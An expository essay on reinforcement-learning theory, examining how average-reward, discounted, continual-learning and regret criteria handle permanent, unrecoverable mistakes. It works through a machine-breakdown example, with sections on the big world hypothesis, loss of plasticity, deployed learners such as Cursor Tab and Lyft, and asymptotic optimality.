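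The dynamics don't determine whether to accept a single toss. Peters and Gell-Mann concede that their methods "produce little insight" into one-shot gambles. They consider such gambles artificial because any gamble affects what a person can do next. Their example is that someone who loses a house cannot bet it again. A permanent outcome does affect everything that follows, but the toss never recurs, so averaging over time gives 2 or 0 depending on how the coin lands. Choosing before it lands requires a way to weigh the possible lives against each other. Expected utility provides one, but the designer has to supply the utility function.

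### Risk-sensitive average reward

Control theorists have their own criterion for long-run risk, which goes back to Howard and Matheson in 1972. It applies an exponential utility to the total reward and then averages over time:

lim (T → ∞) (1/(βT)) · ln E[exp(β(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T))]

β sets the agent's attitude to risk and is negative for an agent that avoids it. For small β, *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) approximates the exponential utility of total reward as its mean plus β/2 times its variance. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026), researchers have studied this kind of utility more thoroughly for average reward than for discounted reward.

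The criterion separates the two gambles that gain treats as equal. With β = −0.01, a toss at every step scores 0.995, slightly below its gain of 1. The variance of the total grows in proportion to T, so the penalty per step stays small. With a single toss the variance grows as T², and the score depends on how long the agent lives:

| Steps | Toss at every step | Single toss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
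| 100 | 0.995 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.07 |
| Limit | 0.995 | 0 |

As the number of steps grows, the score of the single toss tends to 0 for every negative β and to 2 for every positive one. The probabilities of the two outcomes don't affect this limit. If the chance of the permanent 0 were one in a million, the score at β = −0.01 would still fall to 0.14 by 10,000 steps and to 0 in the limit, so a cautious agent would prefer a sure reward of 0.001 a step. With negative β, the limiting score of a gamble between permanent outcomes is the reward of the worst one, so if every policy has some chance of ending in the same permanent 0, all of them score 0.

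Discounting keeps the total reward finite, so the odds still affect the score. At γ = 0.99, the single toss is worth 200 or 0, and the alternative is a certain 80. Under exponential utility, the toss scores 57 at β = −0.01 and 95 at β = −0.001, so an agent with the first setting refuses it and an agent with the second accepts. The designer now has to choose both β and γ. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* presents what it describes as the first Q-learning-style algorithms for this discounted problem, and *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses two recent algorithms for it over finite numbers of steps.

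A learner still has to estimate the formula's expectation from experience. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) remarks that people cannot "play the averages" over a series of decisions when the stakes are very large. An agent with one life sees only one result of a single toss and at most one breakdown of the unrepaired machine.

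## Lifelong learning in a world larger than the agent

The machine example has only two states, and an agent could easily store the right action for each. Researchers in lifelong learning, also called continual learning, study agents that are much too small to store a good solution to their whole environment. Such an agent has to keep revising what it knows for as long as it runs. It also has only one unbroken life, so one might expect this research to deal with lasting mistakes more directly than any other.

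### The big world hypothesis

*The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, 2024) sets out the starting assumption that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent cannot perceive the world's full state or represent the correct value and best action for every state, so it has to rely on approximations. Javed had described the idea similarly in a talk reported by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta.

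The claim covers many problems but not all. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives checkers as an exception, because a program has provably solved the game and further learning cannot improve its results.

A world can have many states without being big in this sense. A camera with 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰¹⁰ different images, but a short rule such as "stop if the centre is dark" covers all of them. On the opposing view, which Javed and Sutton also describe, many problems have such simple solutions, and a neural network with many more parameters than it needs can find them. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, who argue that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical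 model of reality.

These two hypotheses are more compatible than they look. Networks might learn similar representations of the world's general regularities and still lack the capacity to store its particulars, such as the layout of every kitchen a household robot might enter. Whether a model has spare capacity then depends on how much of the task consists of particulars.

Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers won't make the problem disappear, because the world grows as well. Better sensors produce more data for the agent to process, and the other agents and computers in the world benefit from the same hardware improvements. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI agents, gives a reason that doesn't depend on hardware trends. An agent that is part of its environment would need a model of itself to model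 the environment in full detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

The hypothesis also affects whether an agent can rely on resets. Designers can restart a simulator as often as they like, so an agent trained in a good enough simulator could make its worst mistakes there. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed discuss their new company, Oak Lab, and argue that simulators, like agents, are far less complex than the world. If they are right, the agent has to do some of its learning in the world, where it may not be able to start again.

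### From single lives to tracking

Mark Ring's 1994 doctoral thesis described continual learning as the never-ending acquisition of skills, each building on earlier ones. Around the same time, Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing learners with a single life and no resets, whose policies could include instructions for changing themselves. From time to time, such a learner checks whether its rate of reward has risen with each change it has kept. If it hasn't, the learner undoes its most recent changes until the condition holds.

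This procedure can undo a change to the policy but not the effects of what the agent did under it. Suppose a change leads the agent to work the unrepaired machine fast, and the machine breaks. Cancelling the change restores careful work but doesn't repair the machine. As the reward rate falls towards 0, every earlier change starts to look like a failure, and the learner eventually cancels all of them, including those unrelated to the breakdown.

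Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) supplied another part of the idea, which they called tracking. A tracking agent keeps adjusting an approximate solution to suit its current circumstances instead of converging on one solution. This helps when the rules of the environment change, but they showed that it can also help when the rules stay the same and the agent's observations don't reveal the full state.

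For example, suppose a light is on or off and switches with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent has to predict the next observation, 1 for on and 0 for off, but it can store only one number, which it uses as its prediction. The best fixed number is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. An agent that replaces its number with the latest observation at each step is wrong only 1% of the time, so its average squared error is 0.01. The agent therefore does better by continuing to update its number, even though the rule governing the light never changes.

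The Alberta Plan, which Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published in 2022, turned this outlook into a research programme. It calls for agents that treat every moment of their lives alike, with no special training period. Behdin and colleagues describe it as a long-term plan for agents that can sustain open-ended learning.

### Problems in which the best agents never stop learning

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) gave a formal definition of continual reinforcement learning that treats learning as a search through a set of policies. An agent stops learning when it settles on one of them and uses it from then on. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if the agents that perform best on a specified measure never stop searching.

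The vents controller from the discussion of discounting fits this definition. Because it cannot sense whether it is day or night, the best fixed policy in its set earns 0.525 per step. It can do better if it can change its policy after each reward. If the controller opens the vents and receives 1, the step took place during the day, so it should close them next. If it then receives 1.05, that step took place at night, so it should open them again. Switching every step earns an average of 1.025, nearly twice as much, and the controller never settles on any policy in the set.

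If the controller has one bit of memory that records whether the last step was day or night, "open after a night step, close after a day step" becomes a single fixed policy, which also earns 1.025. The environment hasn't changed, but the problem is no longer continual because the agent can settle on this policy. Behdin and colleagues stress that whether a problem is continual depends on the set of policies and the learning rule. In their example, a small neural network has 64 adjustable numbers, and every setting of those numbers is a policy. The agent settles if the learning rule shrinks its step size to zero, but continues to learn if the rule keeps adjusting the step size and never lets it reach zero.

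Abel and colleagues tested this contrast in an environment that switches between different decision processes, comparing Q-learning with a fixed step size to Q-learning with a step size that shrinks so that its estimates converge. According to Behdin and colleagues, the fixed step size consistently did better. A learner with a fixed step size adjusts faster when rewards change. For example, if an action has given a reward of 1 a thousand times and then starts to give 0, a learner that averages all its rewards needs another thousand tries before its estimate falls to 0.5, while a learner with a fixed step size of 0.1 needs seven.

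Under this definition, how much a permanent mistake matters depends on the measure of performance. It counts in full under gain but may count for little under discounting. Requiring that the best agents never stop learning doesn't change this.

The definition also leaves out the difficulty that made the dangerous machine and its safe twin impossible to learn. It classifies each environment separately, according to which agents do best there. With gain as the measure, the best agent for each machine acts correctly from the first step and doesn't need to learn anything. Neither problem is therefore continual, although a learner that doesn't know which machine it has may lose everything. A theorist can include this ignorance by having the machine chosen at random at the start of the agent's life, but then someone has to supply the probability of each machine.

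### Average reward under a limit on computation

Researchers used to test continual learners for separate abilities, such as remembering old tasks, learning new ones quickly and using little memory, without a common scale for comparing these abilities. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single objective, which is to maximize average reward over an endless life within the limits of the agent's computing resources. Each ability is then valued by how much it increases that average.

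They illustrate the problem with an agent that predicts electricity prices. At the end of each month, it discards its neural network and trains a new one on the past twelve months of data. This keeps the network up to date, but it wastes the computation that went into the old network, and the agent can never acquire a skill that takes more than a year of data to learn.

In most learning theory, the learner has something definite to find out. One example in the monograph is an agent that repeatedly chooses which of two coins to toss without knowing how often either lands heads. If heads gives a reward of 1 and the agent tries both coins often enough, its shortfall per toss compared with someone who knew the odds approaches zero, at which point it has nothing more to learn. Kumar and colleagues argue that in continual learning the shortfall typically persists, because a limited agent cannot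 hold all the information it would need to eliminate it. Continuing to adapt can therefore be worthwhile even if the environment's rules never change.

Persistent regret makes permanent mistakes harder to identify. In the theory of communicating environments, regret proportional to T is a sign of failure. In a world larger than the agent, even a very good agent may have regret proportional to T, perhaps 0.05 per step, because it lacks memory. An agent that has broken the unrepaired machine also has regret proportional to T, at 0.8 per step. To tell whether regret comes from limited capacity or a permanent mistake, one has to compare each agent with the best agent of the same size.

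Kumar and colleagues also conclude that an agent needn't remember everything, and that "forgetting non-recurring information is not 'catastrophic'". Researchers in this field usually call forgetting catastrophic when new training erases useful old knowledge, but under average reward only knowledge that will be useful again is worth keeping.

When an agent forgets information it rarely needs, the reward it loses depends on whether it can recover. Suppose a fact prevents one breakdown every million steps. If repairs take 1,000 steps, a careful worker who earns 0.8 per step loses 800 in reward each time it forgets the fact, or about 0.0008 per step overall. An agent with limited memory may reasonably use the space for something that adds 0.001 per step. If nobody repairs the machine, forgetting the fact eventually reduces the average reward from 0.8 to 0. The objective therefore gives the agent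 a good reason to remember the fact, but the agent has to know that the breakdown would be permanent, and it cannot learn this by trying.

In Kumar and colleagues' general description of the environment, each observation can depend in any way on the entire history, so an agent may never recover from an early mistake that lowers every later reward. Although average reward ignores any finite period, it includes this permanent loss in full.

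In this framework, probabilities also represent the designer's uncertainty about the environment. The framework therefore accounts for permanent loss, but if the designer doesn't know whether a machine is safe, the agent's decision to take the risk depends on the designer's initial beliefs.

Mistakes are easier to recover from in the main examples. A personal assistant can adapt after missing a change in its user's working hours, and a poor price prediction today doesn't prevent a good one tomorrow. The claim that agents can safely forget the past is most plausible in such cases, where old mistakes have little lasting effect.

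### A program inside its environment

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two tests for an artificial environment meant to reproduce the difficulties of a big world. Extra capacity should keep helping the agent, without diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. The paper also splits the agent's average error into two terms, which resemble forgetting and an inability to take in new information.

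The usual way to make the world larger than the agent is to limit the agent's memory, computation or energy. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they restrict the benefits of building larger agents. They instead make the agent a program that runs inside its environment.

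They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. With the right starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could run an agent. The cells around the patch would carry the agent's observations and actions. The grid is larger than any such patch, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that there are always some sequences of observations and actions the agent cannot produce.

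They score the agent by a quantity called interactivity. It uses the algorithmic complexity K of a sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence and stops. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest such program when it receives the past as input. Then

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "past" and "future" refer to the agent's own observations and actions. An agent that presses one button forever has interactivity near 0, because a short program can describe its future even without its past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores near 0, because its past doesn't help predict what comes next. A high score requires a future that is hard to describe on its own but easy to predict from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's capability for continually adaptive behaviour, a thesis they describe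 as speculative.

Since no program can compute K in general, they replace it with prediction errors. The agent predicts its own future behaviour with two predictors, one frozen at the present moment and one that keeps learning. Its score is the total squared error of the frozen predictor minus that of the learning one. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is 0. To score above 0, the agent has to keep finding behaviour that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict.

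In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. The predictor was linear, and the policy was a deep network. One version of the policy used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output 0 for negative ones. The other was linear, with the same kind of layers but no ReLUs. The linear network sustained its score by producing actions that followed a slowly changing wave. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped a lot.

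This is one artificial task, and a linear predictor may suit a linear policy. But the result is interesting because the task didn't change during the run, and the network still had to keep up with changes caused by the agent's own learning.

Interactivity does not necessarily fall when the agent makes a ruinous mistake. An agent with a broken machine could keep a high score by pressing the machine's buttons in a complex pattern that it was gradually learning to predict. The mistake lowers the score only if it limits what the agent can do, observe or learn afterwards. The formal definition also gives the agent a fixed rule for updating itself that keeps working whatever the agent observes, even though placing the agent inside the world should make its destruction easier to describe. In the Game of Life, for example, one pattern can destroy another by running into it.

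### Every history is new

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) proposes replacing four of the field's usual foundations together. Behdin and colleagues cite a version that lists Elelimy as first author.

| Usual foundation | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| A Markov decision process, usually with an assumption such as that it is communicating | A history process |
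| Algorithms that produce a finished result, such as an optimal policy | Agents that behave well in response to experience |
| The expected sum of rewards | Regret measured from the situations the agent has reached |
| Episodic test problems | Test problems with no clear Markov state and no resets |

Bowling and Elelimy argue that the four foundations support one another, so it is hard to give up only one. A researcher who wants an algorithm to find an optimal policy needs an environment with a fixed optimal policy that the agent can learn. Episodic test problems provide such environments, and scoring agents on them encourages work on finding optimal policies.

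A history process is a model of the environment in which the next observation may depend on the whole past. A history h is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. The environment e gives the probability of each next observation for every history h and action a. After the history h, the agent in effect faces a new environment,

e_h(h′, a) = e(h·h′, a)

where h·h′ means the history h followed by the further history h′. Histories only get longer, so the agent never faces the same one twice. Bowling and Elelimy describe an agent's life as a series of new worlds, each created by what the agent has done and observed up to then.

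They recognize that the older theory depends on being able to recover. They point out that estimating an expected sum of rewards requires either resetting the environment repeatedly or using a measure that doesn't depend on the starting point, as with an agent that can reliably reverse its actions. In their view, the real world permits neither approach.

However, the definition of a history process makes every step equally irreversible. It doesn't distinguish steps that only lead to a new situation from steps that lead to a worse one, such as the step on which the machine breaks. Adding an hour meter to the machine also made every state new, but careful work still lost nothing.

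The model contains enough information to identify ruinous steps. One could compute the best gain achievable in e_h before and after a step and call the step ruinous if the gain falls. This extends Dai's comparison of best gains from states to histories. The definitions of Abel, Kumar, Lewandowski, Bowling and their co-authors don't require such a comparison, although Kumar's objective penalises the loss whenever it lowers the average.

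Dropping the assumption that the agent can recover also doesn't make learning safer. The dangerous machine and its safe twin are both history processes, so the proof that no learner can have sublinear fixed-start regret on both still holds. Bowling and Elelimy avoid this impossibility by instead comparing the agent with a policy that takes over from wherever the agent has got to.

A big world also makes the idea of a trap less definite. Suppose a machine locks itself after a breakdown, and somebody has to enter a ten-digit code to restart it. The environment is communicating, because some policy enters the right code in ten steps. But an agent that doesn't know the code and tries random numbers needs about ten billion attempts on average, and a small agent may not have room to record which ones it has tried, so for practical purposes it is in a trap. The usual definitions depend on whether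 any policy leads back. Given the limits on the agent that are central to the big world hypothesis, it matters more whether this agent can find such a policy.

### Lasting damage to the learner

Besides permanent damage to the environment, research on neural networks has found that the learner itself can deteriorate. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) studied networks that keep learning new tasks for a very long time. In one test, each task was to distinguish two kinds of picture, and after a period of training the network moved on to a new pair. An early version of the paper reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network.

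This differs from forgetting because the network got worse at learning pictures it had never seen, not at remembering old ones. Abbas and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where agents that cycled through a series of Atari games lost their ability to learn good policies. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that their nonlinear network's collapse may also be a loss of plasticity, and note that linear methods have avoided this loss in other studies.

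One cause is that ReLU units can die. A ReLU outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative. If learning shifts its weights so far that the total is negative for every example the network receives, it always outputs 0. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the network's output, so the learning rule leaves them unchanged. The unit stays dead unless its inputs change enough to make the total positive again. Its condition is close to what is called an absorbing state in an environment, and the network has lost part of its capacity to learn.

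A standard decision process doesn't represent this loss, because it describes the environment, including its rewards and transition probabilities, but not the learner's weights. Even in a communicating environment, an agent can suffer a permanent drop in reward because it can no longer learn the way back. The guarantees for average-reward learning avoid this problem because they apply to particular algorithms, mostly ones that use tables, whose entries don't become harder to update.

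The objective of Kumar and colleagues does include the loss, because it scores the whole agent, including its learning procedure, by average reward. But they use "plasticity" somewhat differently. They are concerned with how an agent should divide limited capacity between keeping old information and taking in new information. An agent may rationally give up some plasticity to remember more, whereas a dead unit neither keeps old information nor takes in new information.

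A damaged network is also easier to repair than a crashed aircraft. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a small number of little-used units new random weights, and found that it kept networks able to learn. These are, in effect, small resets inside the learner while the task continues. Engineers can also save a copy of the weights and restore it later, though the network then loses what it has learned since. Loss of plasticity is therefore permanent only for an agent that has no such procedure and nobody to restore it. But neither remedy makes up for what the agent failed to learn in the meantime, or repairs anything it damaged as a result.

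### Learning after deployment

Most successful reinforcement-learning systems avoid these difficulties because they stop learning before they are deployed. AlphaGo, for example, learned by playing against itself and then faced the Go champion Lee Sedol with a fixed policy. Behdin and colleagues call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue that it is wrong for many deployed systems. Their argument applies to "measurable deployment", in which the environment exceeds the agent's capacity or resources but the agent still receives a trustworthy reward signal.

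They list four reasons why such an agent's situation keeps changing. Its own actions alter the environment, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. The environment also changes by itself through seasons, market shifts or wear. Designers revise the goals, and situations arise that never occurred in training. In their simulated "rusting pendulum", the joint stiffens over time, and a fixed policy eventually fails while a continual learner keeps up.

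One of their practical examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests changes to programmers' code and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions to the current model, train on them and release an update, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the earlier system, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

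The other main example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that learns from the results of matching drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver to a different part of the city, which affects which matches are possible next. Behdin and colleagues report that the system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and increased annual revenue by over $30 million. They describe it as the first documented ride-hailing system to update its matching policy in this way after deployment.

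Both are good examples of useful learning in deployment, but their mistakes are easy to recover from. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and Cursor Tab's training objective includes only the immediate reward for each suggestion. A badly placed driver can drive somewhere else. Lyft checked the safety and performance of its system with switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in the same market and compare the results. This comparison is reliable only if the market recovers from the effects of one policy before the other is tested.

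Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer. Engineers can test it exhaustively, list the ways it fails and establish the limits of its performance before release. A policy that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did in those tests. Lyft's developers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

They answer that the world changes after testing, so a fixed policy may gradually become unsafe unless people retrain it, which carries its own risks. They also cite research on safe reinforcement learning as evidence that safety requires adaptation. Their stated aim is "to make adaptation safer than stagnation", and they recommend continuous monitoring, with fallback policies in case the learner misbehaves.

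The answer is persuasive for gradual changes that give warning. If a robot arm's joints wear slowly, its accuracy declines slowly too, and the agent can correct for this long before the arm fails. The answer is much weaker for sudden, permanent failures. Behdin and colleagues include "black swan" events, rare and very bad outcomes that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible, among the reasons for continued learning. But if the first such event destroys the machine, the reward signal arrives too late to help. A fallback policy doesn't help either unless someone switches to it beforehand. Fixed policies aren't necessarily safer, since they may run into the same disaster. The choice between a fixed policy and continued learning depends on which dangers give warning and on whether exploration creates new ones.

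Many studies of continual learning evaluate agents by average reward. Behdin and colleagues note that this measure requires an environment that is at least weakly communicating, while real systems can suffer "irreversible failures, shutdowns, or terminal user states". They conclude that average reward may hide important differences between agents, and suggest using deviation regret, which evaluates an agent from the situations it encounters.

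## Regret measured from the states the agent has reached

Deviation regret is a form of current-state regret, which compares an agent with the best it could do from the state it has reached. Measures of this kind need neither resets nor assumptions about which states the agent can reach. But once the agent is in a trap, the comparison policy starts there too. On a broken machine every action earns 0, so the agent incurs no further regret.

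Fixed-start regret instead compares the agent with a policy that begins where the agent began and follows its own path. To see how the two differ, write g*(s) for the best gain achievable from state s. Over T steps, the agent's shortfall against the best gain from its starting state s₁ splits into two sums:

T·g*(s₁) − Σ Rₜ = Σ [g*(sₜ) − Rₜ] + Σ [g*(s₁) − g*(sₜ)]

Suppose the agent always works fast on the machine that nobody repairs. In the first sum on the right, it earns 1 against a standard of 0.8 for about 100 steps, then 0 against a standard of 0 after the breakdown, so this sum is about −20. The second sum measures the fall in the best achievable gain, which is 0.8 for every step after the breakdown, or about 0.8T − 80. The total shortfall is therefore about 0.8T − 100, but current-state regret omits the second sum, which is the part that grows with T.

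In a weakly communicating environment, the best gain is the same from every state, so the omitted part is always 0. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, write average-reward regret as the first sum alone and note that existing analyses all assume at least weak communication. Without that assumption, this formula leaves out any permanent loss from entering a state with a lower best gain.

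### Counting the steps on which an agent acts badly

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) distinguishes problems by the access an agent has to its environment. An agent with a simulator can try any state, and one with a reset can return to a random starting state. In the hardest case, the agent has neither and must learn from one unbroken sequence of experience, coping with its own "youthful mistakes".

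Kakade's measure for this case is the sample complexity of exploration. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define it as the number of steps t at which

v(Aₜ, sₜ) < v*(sₜ) − ε

Here Aₜ is the learner's policy at step t, including how it will keep learning, v* is the best achievable discounted value, and ε is the tolerated shortfall. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below some polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

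Strehl and colleagues chose this goal because maximising expected reward under a known prior is intractable except in special cases. They consider it an advantage that their bounds, unlike those for average-reward regret, don't depend on the diameter. This is possible because the definition doesn't require the agent to return to states it has left. They also state that they place no limit on when the algorithm acts badly or how badly it acts.

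With γ = 0.99, careful work on the unrepaired machine is worth 80 and fast work is worth 50.25. An agent that always works fast therefore acts badly at every step until the machine breaks, and at no step after that. The machine takes 100 steps to break on average, and fewer than 300 in about 95% of lives.

This agent learns nothing, yet it meets the PAC-MDP standard on every machine without repairs, whatever the breakdown probability p. Careful work is better only if p exceeds (1 − γ)/(4γ). Otherwise, fast work is optimal and the agent makes no mistakes. When p does exceed that threshold, the machine breaks after fewer than 4γ/(1 − γ) steps on average (396 at γ = 0.99), and the agent makes no mistakes after that. The same rule would fail on some machines with repairs, where the agent could keep making mistakes forever. But it succeeds on both the dangerous machine and its safe twin, even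 though no learner can have low fixed-start regret on both.

### Regret in discounted problems

Liu and Su wanted a standard that suits agents with limited time. They describe two regions joined by a corridor of N states, where the agent starts in the poorer region and loses 1 at each step in the corridor. If the agent has only N steps or fewer, it should stay where it is, although the best gain is in the richer region. They propose γ-regret, in which γ sets how far ahead the standard looks:

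Regret(T) = Σ (1 − γ) v*(sₜ) − Σ Rₜ

Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ turns it into a reward per step, so an intact machine's value of 80 becomes a standard of 0.8. An agent that always works fast receives 1 per step until the machine breaks, after which both its reward and the standard are 0. Its expected γ-regret is about −20, while an agent that always works carefully has a γ-regret of 0. Lower regret is better, so the agent that breaks the machine gets the better score.

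He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, use a definition that does count the expected future loss from a risky action:

Regret(T) = Σ [v*(sₜ) − v(πₜ, sₜ)]

Each fast step on a working machine now adds 80 − 50.25 = 29.75 to the regret, for a total of about 2,975. The regret still stops growing when the machine breaks.

UCBVI-γ, the algorithm of He and colleagues, has regret of at most about √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 for large enough T, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The bound holds regardless of how the states connect. But they acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there, so the guarantee is "not sufficient to ensure a good policy being learned". They consider this the fundamental limitation of learning online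 in discounted problems.

The behavior of UCBVI-γ on the unrepaired machine illustrates the limitation. The algorithm is given the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It initially values every action at the maximum possible, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. It lowers an action's estimate only when the sum of the action's reward, the discounted value of the states that have followed it, and an uncertainty bonus is less than the current estimate.

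1. As long as the machine survives, the figure for fast work is 1 + 0.99 × 100 plus the bonus, which is at least 100. Its estimate therefore stays at 100.
2. The figure for careful work is 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 plus the bonus, or 99.8 plus a bonus that shrinks with use. If the agent keeps working carefully, this eventually falls below 100.
3. From then on the algorithm prefers fast work, and nothing changes its preference until the machine breaks.

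An algorithm with nearly the best possible regret is thus practically certain to break the machine if it runs for long enough.

### Optimality in the limit

Lattimore and Hutter defined a similar standard in 2011 for every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including environments where the next observation depends on the whole past. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, gives their definitions. Values are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

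v*(hₜ) − v(π, hₜ) → 0

where hₜ is the agent's actual history up to step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of this difference approaches 0. Since the best value also starts from hₜ, the paper remarks that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally".

Some agents meet these standards. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again, which makes it weakly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded, but the paper leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

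Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that these standards are dangerous as well as lenient. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point where it becomes inaccessible.

An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and a fixed computable policy, followed from that situation for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. The theorem for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it requires the situation to recur in a positive fraction of all steps. The paper's title comes from the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. The paper argues that an advanced agent in the real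 world that can no longer destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act, and so counts as incapacitated.

In the machine example, the event is a breakdown, which stays accessible as long as the machine works because a single fast step causes it with probability 0.01. The assumption also holds, because no policy earns close to 1 forever. Every asymptotically optimal agent, strong or weak, therefore breaks the machine with probability 1, even when γ is high enough that careful work is the best policy.

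For the proof, suppose the agent works fast n times and then never again. It can't rule out a computable environment that looks identical so far but would pay 1 at every step after one more fast step. In that environment the agent earns 0.8 forever when it could earn 1, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. To be optimal in every computable environment, it must keep returning to fast work, and the chance that the machine survives n fast steps is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows.

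The theorem doesn't establish when the breakdown will come, because the agent must work fast infinitely often but at no minimum rate. An agent that did so only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would work fast 20 times in its first million steps and have an 18% chance of breaking the machine in that time. The theorem also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A designer willing to exclude some environments in advance can build an agent that stops exploring.

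A Bayesian agent may stop exploring for a different reason. In the paper's example, γ = 0.9 and one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards, but the agent assigns probability 0.5 to its reward always being 0. At the start, trying this second action once is worth 0.5875 on the scaled measure, against 0.5 for leaving it alone. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so it stops trying. The agent is then not asymptotically optimal, because the action might eventually have given 1. The paper calls this reasonable, given what exploration can do to an agent.

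### Deviation regret on the machine

Elelimy, Szepesvari, White and Bowling (2025), in the published version of *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, carry the current-state comparison over to history processes, where each history the agent produces counts as a new world. A deviation φ is a rule for changing the agent's policy. The simplest kind replaces it with one fixed policy. Writing Gₜ for the discounted reward from step t over a chosen evaluation horizon, deviation regret is

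ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σ ( E[Gₜ | φ, hₜ] − E[Gₜ | agent, hₜ] )

Both expectations start from hₜ, the history the agent itself has produced before step t. An agent meets the standard for a set of deviations if ρ approaches 0, or falls below it, for all of them. The idea comes from work by Morrill and colleagues on strategic games that players can repeat. The paper's first version, by Bowling and Elelimy alone, used that work's name for it, hindsight rationality.

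The measure can detect failures that can still be corrected. In one experiment, ten agents trained by proximal policy optimization controlled a simulated swimmer without resets. All of them learned for a time but had lost their ability to learn after about 20 million steps. Elelimy and colleagues compared each agent with saved copies of its earlier network, starting from states that the failing agent had reached. The best earlier copy almost always did better, so the agents had positive deviation regret and could have represented a better policy than the one they were using. A fall in average reward would show that something had gone wrong, but not that a better policy was still achievable.

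An agent that always works fast on the unrepaired machine has an average deviation regret of about 2,975/T against the deviation "always work carefully", with γ = 0.99 and a very long horizon. Each step before the breakdown adds 29.75 to the sum, and there are about 100 such steps. After the breakdown, both policies earn 0.

| Steps T | Average deviation regret | Average loss against careful work from the start |
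|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.97 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

The regret vanishes as the loss per step approaches 0.8, the whole of what a careful worker would have earned.

The regret for each step depends on the agent's decision, not on its outcome. An agent that works fast on its first step and carefully after that has a total regret of 0.59, whether or not the first step breaks the machine. This is a reasonable way to treat luck, but an agent that keeps taking the risk stops adding to its regret once the machine breaks.

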